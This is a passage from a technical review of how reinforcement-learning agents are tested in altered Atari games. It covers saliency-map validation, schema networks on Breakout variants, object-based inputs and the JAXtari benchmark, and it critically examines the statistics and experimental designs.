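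All four changes affected the reward, typically because the agent died early. Two of them made the score jump about. The score's saliency pattern hardly changed. Atrey and colleagues conclude that the maps do not determine how the agent will behave, since similar maps went with quite different results.

They also write that all but one of the correlations for the object maps were statistically insignificant, but their appendix gives p-values below 0.001 for three of the four. These p-values mean little, because they appear to have been calculated as if 1,000 successive steps of a game were independent observations, which they are not. The small size of the correlations supports the group better, since even the largest, 0.29, accounts for only about 8 per cent of the variation.

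However, the map was right to mark the score as important, since changing the score did harm the agent. We would also expect constant saliency from a network that depends on the score throughout, because S measures how sensitive the network is to those pixels, not which action they lead to. An agent could depend equally on the digits "40" and "170" and move up for one and down for the other.

The test supports the claim that the agent used the score, but it doesn't show how. If the agent matched each score to a move, a frozen score should have hurt its play about as much as a random one. The group emphasized the two erratic scores, and if those did more harm than the frozen one, the agent may simply have reacted badly to sudden changes in the digits.

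### Moving the enemies

Enemies near the player seemed brighter on the maps, which suggested that the agent watched for nearby enemies to avoid them. The researchers recorded 1,000 frames of ordinary play and compared each enemy's saliency with its distance from the player. Then they moved enemies nearer and further away and measured again. A negative correlation in the table means nearer enemies were brighter.

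| Enemy | Object maps, ordinary play | Object maps, enemy moved | Blur maps, ordinary play | Blur maps, enemy moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.04 | 0.00 | −0.20 | −0.13 |
| 2 | −0.30 | 0.04 | −0.19 | 0.13 |
| 3 | 0.12 | −0.02 | −0.28 | −0.01 |
| 4 | −0.28 | −0.03 | −0.32 | 0.00 |
| 5 | 0.05 | −0.06 | −0.22 | 0.03 |

The −0.30 for enemy 2 is probably a misprint for −0.03, which would match the p-value printed beside it.

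Atrey and colleagues report no correlation in either condition. This is roughly true of the object maps, apart from enemy 4. But in the blur maps, all five enemies were somewhat brighter when they were near in ordinary play, so the impression that prompted the test had some basis. When the researchers set the distances themselves, the relation disappeared for four enemies and remained weakly for the fifth. Something else must have produced most of the relation seen in ordinary play, perhaps the part of the board or the stage of the game in which enemies usually come close. This is a better argument for intervening than the one the group makes, because recorded play alone would have misled them here.

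The gradient maps gave a correlation of exactly zero for every enemy that was moved, which looks more like a failed measurement than a real result.

The distance measure is also flawed because it adds the horizontal and vertical gaps between player and enemy. In a maze, an enemy on the next parallel line can be close by this measure but harmless for several seconds. If an agent watched only enemies on its own line, the test would understate how closely it attends to nearby threats. Some relation between distance and saliency should still remain, but the group found almost none with the object maps. This fits the suspicion from the Toybox experiments that such agents learn the enemies' usual routes instead of watching for danger.

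### When the map does not follow the object

Like Toybox's acceptance tests, the method relies on the assumption that a trained agent should respond the same way to states that mean the same thing. If a network treats a tunnel on the left and a tunnel on the right as unrelated pictures, even a perfectly accurate saliency map would change when the tunnel moves, because the network's response has changed.

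A failed prediction therefore has two possible explanations. Either the map misrepresents the network, or the map is accurate and the researcher has misinterpreted it. Both are a problem for anyone who wants to explain the agent from the map alone, so the group's advice to treat maps as a source of hypotheses still holds. But the tests do not show that the maps are poor measures of a network's sensitivity. To separate the two explanations, a tester would have to record the agent's behaviour as well. The map is misleading if the ball goes to the moved tunnel but the brightness does not, and accurate if neither does.

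If a tester removes a salient object and the agent's play does not change, the result is also ambiguous, because the agent may be getting the same information from another source. A tester who suspects this has to remove both sources or make them disagree.

Atrey and colleagues add that repeated changes would not work well with recurrent agents, which carry a memory from one step to the next, because the agent may remember the earlier changes. Their own agents had no such memory, but those that Greydanus and colleagues studied did, so the method is harder to apply to the kind of agent behind the "tunneling mode" claim. Each test in the 2019 paper also covers a single game and training method. The group says that its choice of agent was arbitrary and that the methods matter more than the particular results.

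### Pong's hidden opponent

Pong has since provided a clearer example of a misleading map. In *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024) trained PPO agents whose maps highlighted the ball and both paddles, as one would hope. When they made the opponent's paddle invisible without changing how it played, the agents' scores fell to the level of random play. DQN agents showed similar drops.

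The game's program makes the opponent follow the ball's height with a small delay, so the two heights are more than 99 per cent correlated. An agent can therefore place its paddle by watching the opponent and largely ignore the ball. Agents that never received the opponent's position learned to play both versions, so hiding the opponent does not make the game unplayable. But a blank space where a paddle should be might disrupt a network for other reasons. A second altered version avoids this problem by keeping the opponent visible but motionless while the ball travels towards the agent. In their later HackAtari paper, Delfosse and colleagues report that this change also lowers the score.

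*Architecting and Visualizing Deep Reinforcement Learning Models* (2021) had already described the same weakness in a home-made Pong. An agent trained against an opponent that always tracked the ball played no better than random when it faced a human or an opponent that tracked the ball only part of the time.

The maps correctly marked the opponent's paddle, which the agent relied on, but they also marked the ball, so a viewer would naturally assume that the agent used the ball to decide where to go. In the HackAtari paper, Delfosse and colleagues argue that altering the game is the only way to expose such a shortcut. But they first noticed this one in an agent whose decisions they could read as a tree of simple rules, and then used the altered games to confirm it in other agents.

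### Maps that predicted a failure

The best evidence in favour of saliency maps comes from Beylier, Selder and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*. For each agent, they added up the saliency inside each object over a fixed set of 50 screens, rather than judging single pictures by eye. This gave a percentage for the ball, the paddle, the bricks and the score. They did this for ten agents trained with each of four methods: A2C, PPO, DQN and QR-DQN, a variant of DQN that predicts a range of possible rewards.

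In Breakout, the bricks received about 60 per cent of the saliency in DQN and QR-DQN agents and about 20 per cent in A2C and PPO agents. The researchers then changed the bricks' colour, which doesn't affect the game's difficulty. DQN and QR-DQN agents lost nearly all their reward, while A2C and PPO agents lost almost none. As a control, the researchers recoloured the score display and the wall above the bricks, which cover a similar number of pixels but which none of the agents relied on much. This had no measurable effect on any agent. Three other ways of computing saliency gave the same results about which agents relied on the bricks.

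This design is stronger than the 2019 study's because the maps predicted which agents would fail as well as which change would harm them, and because the control makes it unlikely that any unfamiliar colour would have done the same damage. But the four methods fall into only two groups. DQN and QR-DQN learn from a large store of past play, while A2C and PPO learn from recent play, and that difference might affect both saliency and robustness. It would help to compare the ten DQN agents with one another. If the maps are right, the agents with the most saliency on the bricks should lose the most.

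The original Atari games gave Beylier and colleagues too little control, so they also built a version of Pong with a second ball. Some agents earned a reward for returning the second ball and others did not. In 100 trials where an agent could reach only one ball, agents mostly went for the ball that had received more saliency, and swapping the balls' colours made no difference. Agents that earned nothing for returning the second ball still gave it some saliency and sometimes played it.

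These results are consistent with those of Atrey and colleagues, because the two studies tested different claims. Beylier and colleagues predicted which object an agent depends on, and the prediction held. Atrey and colleagues' 2019 study, like the Pong experiment, tested accounts of how an agent uses an object, most of which failed. A saliency map of Breakout can help predict that recolouring the bricks will ruin a DQN agent's play, but it does not establish that the agent is aiming for a gap between them.

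### Checking the method itself

Maier, Bayer and Krauss (2026) argue in *A Differentiable Atari VCS* that tests on agents will always leave this uncertainty, because nobody has independent knowledge of how the network reaches its decisions. They propose testing explanation methods on an equally complex system whose workings are fully known, and they chose the Atari console. The idea comes from Jonas and Kording (2017), who applied the standard methods of neuroscience to a processor from the same family as the Atari's and found that the methods did not reveal how it works.

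Researchers have rebuilt the Atari console in software that runs the original cartridges and exactly matches a reference emulator's memory and screen in 64 games. Unlike an ordinary emulator, this version can also calculate gradients, which estimate how changing any byte of the game's program or memory would alter a given pixel. A researcher could apply a gradient-based saliency map to it to identify the byte that controls the player's position, then look up the right answer to check the map.

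So far Maier and colleagues have demonstrated this only on the path from the joystick to the screen, and they have not ranked any explanation methods. A method that passed would still need testing on agents, because a game's program stores the player's position in a particular byte, while a trained network spreads its calculations over many thousands of numbers.

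## Breakout with changed rules, and agents that see objects

The agents described so far learned from pictures, and many played badly once researchers altered the game. A year before Toybox appeared, *Schema Networks* (Kansky, Silver and colleagues, 2017) described a program that learned one small version of Breakout and then played several others with no further training. The program received labeled objects instead of a picture. Kansky's group, at the California company Vicarious AI, wrote its own versions of Breakout for the test.

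### The variants

The ball, paddle and bricks behave in nearly the same way in every variant, but an agent has to play differently to score well.

- Offset Paddle: the paddle sits a few pixels higher than usual.
- Middle Wall: a wall in the middle of the screen blocks the ball, so the agent has to aim around it.
- Random Target: when the ball hits any brick in a group, the whole group disappears and comes back in a random place.
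- Juggling: there are no bricks, and the agent has to keep three balls in play.
- Half Negative Bricks: the bricks on one half of the wall are worth +1 and those on the other half −1.

Random Target changes a rule as well as the layout, since hitting one brick in ordinary Breakout does not remove its neighbours.

The main comparison agent used A3C, the forerunner of A2C, in which many copies of the game update one network at different times.

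### How a schema network learns and plans

A schema is a rule of the form "if these conditions hold now, this will be true at the next time step". For example, a schema might be "if the ball is touching a red brick now, there will be a reward at the next time step". The program learns its schemas in four steps.

1. A vision system turns each screen into a list of entities. In these experiments every pixel of every object was an entity, with a label such as "ball", "wall" or a particular part of the paddle.
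2. For each entity at each moment, the program records the entity's own label, the labels of its neighbours within a fixed distance, and what happened one step later.
3. It searches for a rule that never makes a false prediction in these records, and strips out every condition the rule can do without.
4. It sets aside the cases that the rule explains, looks for another rule to cover the rest, and continues until it reaches a limit on the number of rules.

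The aim is to make this quantity as small as possible:

share of wrong predictions + C × total number of conditions in the rules

The constant C sets how heavily the program weighs simplicity against accuracy. Finding the best set of rules is too slow for all but very small games, so the program adds rules one at a time. Short rules also help with new layouts. If every red brick in the training records had a wall beside it, a rule that required the wall would predict the rewards as well as one that didn't, but it would fail if the wall moved.

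To choose its moves, the program copies each rule to every screen position and every step within a short look-ahead window. It searches forward from the present for rewards that seem reachable and picks the soonest. Then it searches backward from that reward for actions that lead to it, and tries another reward if there are none. The backward search is necessary because the forward search can mistake unreachable rewards for reachable ones, since it treats an object that could move to A or to B as able to be in both places. The program also avoids as many negative rewards as it can, performs the actions it has found, and plans again.

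When the game changes, the planner works out new actions from the old rules, so the program has no fixed policy that could become outdated. A rule about a ball touching a paddle still holds when the paddle is higher up, because its conditions refer only to things close together. An A3C agent, by contrast, learns which action suits which picture, and a wall in the middle of the screen changes both the picture and the best action.

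### The scores

The schema network trained on 100,000 frames of a smaller game, Mini Breakout, so even the standard game was new to it. A3C trained on 200,000 frames of the standard game. For Half Negative Bricks, both trained for 200,000 frames on walls with the −1 bricks in random places. The table gives the average score per episode and its standard deviation.

| Variant | A3C, picture only | A3C, picture and object labels | Schema network |
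|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | not given | not given | 36.3 ± 6.2 |
| Offset Paddle | 0.6 ± 20.1 | 11.1 ± 17.4 | 41.4 ± 6.3 |
| Middle Wall | 9.6 ± 17.4 | 8.0 ± 14.6 | 35.2 ± 12.2 |
| Random Target | 6.8 ± 5.0 | 6.9 ± 6.2 | 21.4 ± 5.0 |
| Juggling | −39.4 ± 14.6 | −17.5 ± 17.4 | −0.1 ± 0.3 |
| Half Negative Bricks | −3.8 ± 7.6 | 1.6 ± 6.4 | 5.8 ± 4.3 |

The schema network did no worse when the paddle was moved and only slightly worse when the wall was added. In Juggling it almost never dropped a ball. The comparison on the first four variants favours A3C, because Kansky and colleagues averaged its best two training runs out of five but all five runs of the schema network. They also averaged the screen over whole games with the middle wall, and the resulting images show that the schema network usually steered the ball around the wall.

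The evidence about A3C is weaker. Kansky and colleagues conclude that A3C failed to recognise what the variants have in common, but the table has no A3C score for the standard game, so we can't tell how much skill A3C lost. It may not have had much, since 200,000 frames is less than an hour of play at 60 frames a second, and the Toybox agents trained for 10 to 50 million steps. If A3C could barely play standard Breakout, it would also do badly on the variants.

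Half Negative Bricks avoids part of this problem, because an agent that hits both halves equally often averages about zero however well it returns the ball. A3C's averages were near zero. The schema network scored 5.8, which shows some preference for the good half, although this is within one standard deviation of the score of A3C with object labels.

The group also tried a progressive network, which freezes a trained network and connects a new one to it, so the new one can reuse what the first learned. After training on a larger standard game, the progressive network needed many more frames to learn Middle Wall. The schema network learned nothing new during those frames because it already had every rule it needed.

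### What the program received for free

The vision system gave the schema network the position and label of every object pixel without errors, so the network only had to learn which labels mattered.

Kansky and colleagues gave one of the two A3C agents nearly the same information by adding 34 layers to the three colour layers of its picture. Four of the added layers marked which kind of object each pixel belonged to, and 30 marked the parts of the paddle. No layers marked the parts of the bricks, which have no effect on play.

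These layers seem to have helped in Juggling and perhaps with the offset paddle, though the scores there vary too much to be sure. They made no difference in Middle Wall and Random Target. Information about where the objects were was evidently not enough for A3C, at least after so little training. The schema network had other advantages, because its design assumes that causes are close to their effects, that objects stay where they are unless a rule moves them, and that an agent should plan.

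### Does it show that agents can extrapolate?

Witty and colleagues cite this study as evidence that an agent can pass their extrapolation test "with an appropriate representation". This matters to their argument because we could learn little about deep Q-networks from a test that no learning agent could pass.

It works fairly well for that purpose. No play from the normal start of Breakout leads to a raised paddle, a wall in the middle or three balls, so these are unreachable states in Witty and colleagues' sense. Their definition of extrapolation also requires near-optimal play, which testers can rarely check. They can in Juggling, because the best possible score is zero, and the program came close to it. Random Target fits less well, because Witty and colleagues class a change to the game's rules as transfer to a new task.

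However, the rules and the planner seem to account for most of the difference, rather than the "appropriate representation". A3C with object labels had almost the same representation and did far worse. Witty and colleagues were testing networks that have neither rules nor a planner.

A schema network would probably not have coped with Amidar itself either. The learning method breaks down if the same situation has different outcomes, and Kansky and colleagues removed such contradictions from their records beforehand. An Amidar enemy follows a timetable, so it may turn left at a junction on one visit and right on the next, with nothing nearby to explain the difference. Rules about neighbouring objects could not predict that turn, so a planner could not use them to avoid the enemy. Kansky and colleagues acknowledge that their study was limited to deterministic games and assumed perfect knowledge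 of the objects.

### Object layers in the original Atari games

Later researchers kept the ordinary learning methods and changed only the input. Davidson (2020), in *Investigating Simple Object Representations in Model-Free Deep Reinforcement Learning*, argued that such agents lack a critical ability to represent objects. Blüml, Derstroff and colleagues (2026), in *Do Object Channels Improve Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning?*, systematically tested one way of supplying object information. An object channel is an extra picture layer for one kind of object, with ones where such an object is and zeros elsewhere, much like the layers that Kansky and colleagues gave A3C. A standard Atari network can use these layers without redesign. Blüml and colleagues report that the channels substantially improve play in altered games and only slightly reduce performance in unaltered ones. Combining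 the channels with the ordinary picture also gave better results than pixels alone, and the agents needed less play to learn.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning via Object-Centric Attention* (2025), a closely related preprint, gives detailed scores for the same kind of input. It reports results for PPO agents trained on twelve Atari games for 40 million frames, with three seeds for each kind of input, and tested on altered games from HackAtari. The inputs were ordinary pixels, the object layers, binary masks that show every object as a plain shape on an empty background, and a list of object positions. The scores below are averages over the middle half of the results.

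| Game | Pixels | Binary masks | Object layers | Object list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout, unaltered | 290 | 360 | 380 | 49 |
| Breakout, paddle and ball redder | 52 | 349 | 374 | 47 |
| Amidar, unaltered | 565 | 520 | 526 | 199 |
| Amidar, enemies drawn as pigs | 555 | 531 | 108 | 322 |
| Freeway, unaltered | 32 | 33 | 33 | 30 |
| Freeway, all cars black | 23 | 33 | 33 | 30 |
| Freeway, all cars stopped at the edge | 7 | 0 | 8 | 0 |

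In Breakout, making the paddle and ball slightly redder cut the pixel agent's score by more than 80 per cent but barely affected the others. This is partly a result of their design, because a colour change doesn't alter their layers at all if the program that finds the objects still labels them correctly. The result shows that the remedy works, but it is weak evidence of what the agent learned.

When pigs replaced the usual enemies in Amidar, the agent with object layers lost about 80 per cent of its score, while the agent with binary masks, in which all objects look alike, lost nothing. The object finder probably treated the pigs as a different kind of object, so they no longer appeared in the enemies' layer. If so, the agent with object layers relied on seeing the enemies. The Toybox experiments had left open whether their own agents did.

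Object-based input did not help when the game's behaviour changed. In Freeway, the player walks a chicken across a busy road, and stopping all the cars at the edge of the screen makes the task trivial. Every agent did much worse there than in normal traffic, although agents that understood cars as obstacles would have crossed. These agents had probably learned to move in response to patterns of passing traffic, which can be learned from objects as readily as from pixels. The preprint similarly concludes that filtering the picture is not enough when the game's logic changes.

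The agent given an object list kept 96 per cent of its Breakout score when the game was altered, which looks robust, but it scored only 49 in the unaltered game. Reports of how much of its score an agent keeps should also give its score in the unaltered game.

### Positions relative to the player

The list's poor showing raises the question of how an agent should receive positions. Most lists give each object's place on the screen. Derstroff, Blüml and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing Object-Centric Reinforcement Learning*, subtract the player's position from every object's position, and the player's velocity from every velocity:

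relative position = position of object − position of player

In Asterix, the player runs along platforms and collects items such as cauldrons. If the player is at (1, 0) and a cauldron is at (1, 5), the cauldron's position relative to the player is (0, 5). It is also (0, 5) if the player is on another platform at (3, 4) and the cauldron is at (3, 9). An agent that receives screen positions has to learn these as separate cases, although the right move is the same in both.

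Derstroff and colleagues trained PPO agents on 13 Atari games with five seeds each. They used two networks for the object lists. The simpler one reads the whole list as one fixed row of numbers. The other, a transformer, treats the objects as an unordered set and weighs them against one another. Scores are scaled so that random play is 0 and a human player is 1. The last two columns show the share of its score that each agent lost in altered games from HackAtari and in games where the researchers shifted the whole picture.

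| Input | Network | Unaltered score | Lost in altered games | Lost when shifted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixels | convolutional | 0.69 | 7% | 88% |
| Screen positions | simple | 0.62 | 62% | 44% |
| Screen positions | transformer | 0.54 | 30% | 50% |
| Relative positions | simple | 0.77 | 7% | 5% |
| Relative positions | transformer | 1.10 | 4% | 1% |

When given objects' screen positions, both networks did worse than agents that saw pixels in the unaltered games, and much worse in the altered ones. So giving an agent objects can make it more fragile. Agents given relative positions avoided this problem, but in the altered games they only matched the agents that saw pixels. They did clearly better when the picture shifted, because subtracting one position from another gives the same result wherever the scene is. Derstroff and colleagues treat the shifted-picture results as a check on their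 mathematics.

The pixel agents' 7 per cent loss is surprisingly small compared with the collapses in Breakout and Boxing. In Boxing, the preprint's pixel agent's score fell from 96 to −2 when the boxers changed colour. The averaging may explain part of the difference, because it discards the worst quarter of the results, which is where such collapses would appear. The two studies may also have altered the games in different ways.

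In a further experiment with Tag, a simple chasing game, the agent caught its target 22.4 times per episode when positions were relative to the player, and 1.8 times with screen positions. Positions measured from a fixed landmark also stay the same when the whole scene shifts, but with them the agent made only 1.4 catches. This suggests that relative positions help when they are measured from the point that matters for the decision, which in Tag is the player. Schema networks build in something similar, since their rules refer to an object's neighbours and not to places on the screen.

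Researchers still have to choose that point by hand for each game, and Derstroff and colleagues assume that the object finder makes no mistakes. They read the objects from the emulator's memory. A rewritten game doesn't need this step. *JAXtari* (Delfosse, Emunds and colleagues, 2026) supplies object positions directly from the game state, although the learning curves of its object-based agents match those in ALE less closely than the curves of its pixel agents do.

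## JAXtari: altering many rewritten games at once

Toybox offers three Atari games, and its developers no longer work on it. HackAtari covers more than 33 games, but it can change only what an original game keeps in the console's memory. In 2026 Delfosse and colleagues presented JAXtari, which avoids both limits with new versions of 45 Atari games, written from scratch in JAX, a Python library that runs programs on graphics processors. Several members of the group had built HackAtari, and students in a practical course at the Technical University of Darmstadt helped write the games.

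The group chose 15 of the games as a benchmark: Asteroids, Beam Rider, Breakout, Enduro, Freeway, Frostbite, Gravitar, Kangaroo, Montezuma's Revenge, Ms. Pac-Man, Phoenix, Pong, Seaquest, Skiing and Tennis. Breakout is the only one of Toybox's three games on this list. The other two, Space Invaders and Amidar, are among the 45. Space Invaders has several ready-made changes, but Amidar and 21 other games have none yet.

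### Games on the graphics processor

Toybox's developers kept their games off the graphics processor so that only the agent's neural network would use it. JAXtari runs both the games and the network there. A graphics processor can do one calculation on many sets of numbers at once, so it can advance thousands of copies of a game together. JAXtari also doesn't have to copy the game's images from one processor to another.

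Each game is a function that takes the current state and the agent's action, and returns the next state, what the agent sees, the reward and whether the game has ended. The function stores nothing between calls, so a researcher can edit any variable in the state before passing it back. The state also holds the key used to generate the game's random numbers, so two runs from the same state with the same actions are identical. This helps when comparing an altered game with an unaltered one.

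The code that draws the screen is separate from the rules. An agent can receive pixels, a list of objects, or both. The list includes only what a player could see on the screen, not hidden counters such as the time until an enemy reappears. The game runs faster for an agent that uses only the list, because it doesn't have to draw the screen. For agents that use pixels, JAXtari typically draws only every fourth frame, directly at the small size the network needs.

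JAXtari does not include Atari's artwork. Users without a licence for the original games can use plain coloured rectangles instead. An agent trained on rectangles may respond differently to a change of colour than one trained on the original artwork, so anyone who publishes such a test should say which artwork the agent saw.

### How much faster it is

On a single graphics processor, every game in the benchmark reaches at least a million steps per second. For comparison, the group ran the original games on a machine with 256 processor threads, using the two fastest ways of running many copies at once. ALE's own version reached at most 360,000 steps per second and the program EnvPool at most 280,000. With pixels, JAXtari was about five times as fast on average. With object lists, simple games such as Pong and Freeway passed 100 million steps per second.

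The project's documentation page, Jaxtari, advertises a much larger speedup, with training "up to 16,000x faster". The paper's times do not support this. An agent that receives object lists trains for 100 million steps in about 8 minutes on average. If JAXtari were 16,000 times as fast, the same training with the emulator would take 89 days, but according to the paper, emulator runs take several hours. A factor of 16,000 is conceivable only for running the simplest games without rendering images, compared with a single copy of the emulator.

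Even the fivefold gain lets researchers run many variants quickly. Foley and colleagues' Breakout tests would have needed at most 249 million frames, which Toybox would take nearly ten hours to run. At a million frames per second, JAXtari would produce them in about four minutes, and ALE's parallel version would take about twelve. Most of the improvement since 2018 therefore comes from running many games at once, which researchers can now also do with the original games. These estimates leave out the time the networks take to choose moves.

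Playing all the altered games took 2 hours of processor time, out of roughly 500 for the whole project. Training took far more, and it is fast only when thousands of copies of a game run together. With 2,048 copies, agents that see pixels took 32 minutes on average to train for 100 million steps. For the main experiments, the group used 8 copies to match the standard settings for the emulator. Those runs took 180 hours in total, or more than an hour for each run of 10 million steps.

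### Removing Kangaroo's monkeys

In Kangaroo, the player is a mother kangaroo who climbs ladders to rescue her joey at the top of the screen. Monkeys punch her and throw coconuts, and she scores points by punching them. Agents trained on the game tend to stay and punch monkeys instead of climbing. A researcher can check this by removing the monkeys, and Delfosse and colleagues give code for two ways to do it.

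The first is an internal modification, which changes the game before JAX compiles it. The game has a function that moves the monkeys, times their throws and awards points for punching them. The researcher writes a replacement that leaves the monkeys as they were at the start and adds nothing to the score, then passes its name to JAXtari when creating the game. JAX compiles the game with the replacement in place, so the alteration adds no time during play. Internal modifications can also change fixed numbers, such as an enemy's speed, and swap the artwork.

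The other way is a post-step modification, which leaves the rules unchanged and corrects the state after every step. In the Kangaroo example, it sets the monkeys' status, positions and throwing timers to zero. The ordinary rules still run before each correction, so any points they award remain. This is unlikely to matter in Kangaroo, because a monkey that vanishes after one step can't reach the player. Post-step modifications suit simple interventions, such as holding the joey in one place.

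The division resembles Toybox's Config and State, but an internal modification can replace a rule as well as a value, without edits to the game's own code. HackAtari can't replace rules directly. It also can't move Kangaroo's ladders, because the original game doesn't store their positions in memory. JAXtari already has changes that centre the ladders, mirror them or add a fourth. A researcher could also use an internal modification to replace the timetable that Amidar's enemies follow, but would have to write it first.

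### The ready-made changes

JAXtari has about 250 ready-made changes for 23 games. Kangaroo has the most, with 25. Researchers can combine the changes freely, and the developers invite users to share their own on the *Basic Usage* page, which spells the name "JAXAtari".

| Game | Change | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Breakout | gravity | pulls the ball downwards at regular intervals |
| Breakout | drift | pushes the ball steadily to the right |
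| Breakout | large or small paddle | sets the paddle's size to 40 or 4 |
| Breakout | speed | keeps the ball at top speed throughout |
| Breakout | colours | recolours the ball, paddle or bricks |
| Space Invaders | left, middle or right shield removed | erases one shield |
| Space Invaders | shields shifted | moves all the shields sideways |
| Space Invaders | no danger | removes all the shields and makes the aliens' fire harmless |
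| Space Invaders | steered shot | keeps a fired shot level with the cannon as it moves |

To repeat Tosch and colleagues' shield test, a researcher would combine two of the shield removals, leaving one shield standing. None of the Breakout changes matches the Toybox tests, because none sets the launch angle or the arrangement of bricks. A researcher would have to write code to edit the bricks in the game state.

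### Training and testing

The group followed its HackAtari protocol. It trained PPO agents on the unaltered game for 10 million steps (40 million frames), clipping rewards in the usual way, and then ran them on the altered versions with no further training (zero-shot evaluation). It trained agents from three seeds and ran ten games per seed for each change.

The evaluation ran without sticky actions, and each agent always chose the move its policy rated highest. Each run began with up to 30 idle moves, which added some variation. In a game with little randomness of its own, ten such runs may be nearly identical, which would leave the three seeds as the main source of independent evidence.

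Ten million training steps is also short for some games. The developers say that longer training makes a marked difference in Seaquest and Montezuma's Revenge. After 100 million steps, the group's Seaquest agent scored more than 150,000 points before reaching the limit on game length. An agent that does badly in an altered version of either game after 10 million steps may not have learned the original well.

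For each test, the group asks researchers to report the agent's score in the unaltered game, its score in the altered game, and the change in performance.

### The performance-change measure

Performance change, or PC, compares how far the agent scores above random play in the two versions:

PC = [(S_mod − R_mod) − (S_org − R_org)] ÷ |S_org − R_org|

S_org and S_mod are the agent's scores in the original and modified games, and R_org and R_mod are the scores of random play. A value of 0 means no change. A value of −1, or −100 per cent, means the agent does no better than random play in the modified game, and a value below −1 means it does worse.

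Here is an example with invented numbers. The agent scores 200 in the unaltered game.

| Version | Agent | Random play | Agent's lead | Performance change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 200 | 20 | 180 | n/a |
| Change A | 80 | 50 | 30 | −83% |
| Change B | 250 | 100 | 150 | −17% |

For change A, the performance change is (30 − 180) ÷ 180 = −0.83. The agent's raw score fell by only 60 per cent, but random play became more rewarding and could earn most of what the agent still scored. Under change B, the agent's score rose, but its performance change is still negative because random play gained more than the agent did. That can be fair if the agent missed easy points. In a game with a maximum score, though, an agent already near the maximum can't gain enough points to keep its lead over random play.

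The measure is less reliable when the agent starts close to random play, because it divides by the agent's lead over random play in the original game. In the HackAtari tests of Space Invaders, the human volunteers' raw score rose by 21 per cent when the shields moved, but their lead over random play grew from 100 to 161 points, so their performance change is +61 per cent. If an agent's original lead is only a few points, luck can produce a change of several hundred per cent, and if it has no lead, the change is undefined. This could easily happen in Montezuma's Revenge, where standard agents rarely find any reward.

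### What happened in the altered games

The agents did worse in most of the altered games and rarely improved. Delfosse and colleagues report drops even in simplified games, and say that new artwork alone broke pixel-based agents in several games. They give the figures for individual games and changes only in a chart.

They also plot the size of each change regardless of direction, and take the fact that it stays well above zero as a sign that the agents consistently collapse. This is weak evidence, because the size of a change can't be negative. If an agent scored a little more in one set of games and a little less in another, purely by luck, the average size would still be above zero. The group could have measured the effect of luck by testing the agents twice on the unaltered game and treating the second test as an altered version.

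The HackAtari paper gives a better idea of how large the effects are, because Delfosse and colleagues made many of the same changes in the original games and reported the agents' scores. The table shows the scores of their PPO agents, which trained for 200 million frames.

| Kind of change | Change | Unaltered | Altered |
|---|---|---|---|
| New colours | Breakout, all bricks red | 391 | 413 |
| New colours | Breakout, paddle and ball red | 391 | 4 |
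| New colours | Freeway, all cars black | 31 | 25 |
| Simplification | Kangaroo, no monkeys or coconuts | 13,525 | 0 |
| Simplification | Seaquest, no enemies | 1,836 | 0 |
| Simplification | Frostbite, ice blocks still and in line | 301 | 9 |
| Simplification | Pong, opponent still while the ball approaches the agent | 18 | −15 |
| Harder or different | Ms. Pac-Man, three other mazes | 7,225 | 326 to 357 |
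| Harder or different | Bank Heist, two police cars in constant pursuit | 1,062 | 0 |

Colour changes had very uneven effects, which an average over all of them would hide. Red bricks made no difference to the Breakout agent, but a red paddle and ball ruined its play.

The Kangaroo result is the clearest of the simplifications. With the monkeys removed, an agent that relied on punching them for points was bound to lose those points. It could still have collected fruit and rescued the joey, but it scored 0, so it did neither. This fits the suspicion that it had never learned to climb. According to the JAXtari paper, agents discover the same shortcut in the rewritten Kangaroo, and another one in Bank Heist.

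The HackAtari group tested which changes make a game easier with about 130 volunteers. Each volunteer practised one of 15 games, then played it for 15 minutes unaltered and 15 minutes altered. Average scores rose in the altered versions of 13 games, including all four simplifications in the table and Breakout with a red paddle and ball. They fell slightly in Bank Heist and more clearly in Ms. Pac-Man, so those two changes did not make the games easier, at least for people with so little practice.

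But the volunteers always played the altered version last, so practice may explain some of the rise in their scores. They also had 15 minutes to get used to the change, while the agents could not learn at all. The comparison would have been fairer if half the volunteers had played the altered game first, or if the researchers had compared only each person's first few altered games with the agents' scores. Still, practice seems unlikely to explain the whole difference between people who improve when the monkeys are removed and an agent whose score drops from 13,525 to 0.

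### When a lower score is ambiguous

Delfosse and colleagues warn that some changes alter the goal, the difficulty or the best strategy, so a lower score can mean different things. They recommend reporting visual changes, changed dynamics, changed rewards, simplifications and harder variants separately, and have labelled each ready-made change with its type and expected effect. However, their main chart combines the changes within the benchmark.

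Reward changes are the most misleading kind of change in a zero-shot test. One change to Kangaroo penalises the player for punching monkeys, and one to Phoenix takes away 50 points for every shot. An agent that has stopped learning doesn't use the reward, so it will play as before, apart from any effect of seeing a different score on the screen. Its total falls because the same moves earn fewer points. A person who hadn't been told about the new rule would also keep punching for a while. The test can show how often an agent punches, but not whether it understands the game.

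Changes to Breakout's physics are harder to interpret. Gravity and drift bend the ball's path, so an agent will miss if it predicts the landing place from straight lines or follows a memorised routine. A small paddle makes the game harder for any player. A large paddle is a more useful test, because an agent that places its paddle correctly should return at least as many balls with a wider one. If it does worse, the unfamiliar image may have disrupted its play, or it may have relied on hitting the ball with a particular part of the paddle.

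A change can also do more than its name suggests. In Kangaroo, the change called "chickens" replaces the monkeys' artwork and also stops them from throwing coconuts. The paper's example of swapping coconuts for fireballs also makes the objects larger. One change to Beam Rider draws every type of enemy as the same white saucer, and this visual change also removes information that a good player might use. If an agent's score falls after any of these, a tester can't tell which part of the change was responsible. The "no danger" option in Space Invaders has the same problem, because the shields block the player's own shots as well as the aliens' fire.

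For the harder variants, a tester could train a separate agent on each altered game for comparison, as Witty and colleagues did with Amidar. JAXtari makes this practical on a large scale. The 15 benchmark games have about 190 ready-made changes, and training one pixel-based agent on each for 100 million steps would take roughly 100 hours on one graphics processor, or 300 hours with three seeds. Delfosse and colleagues report only zero-shot tests so far, so it is not yet clear how much of each drop in performance any agent could have avoided.

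## How closely a rewritten game must match the original

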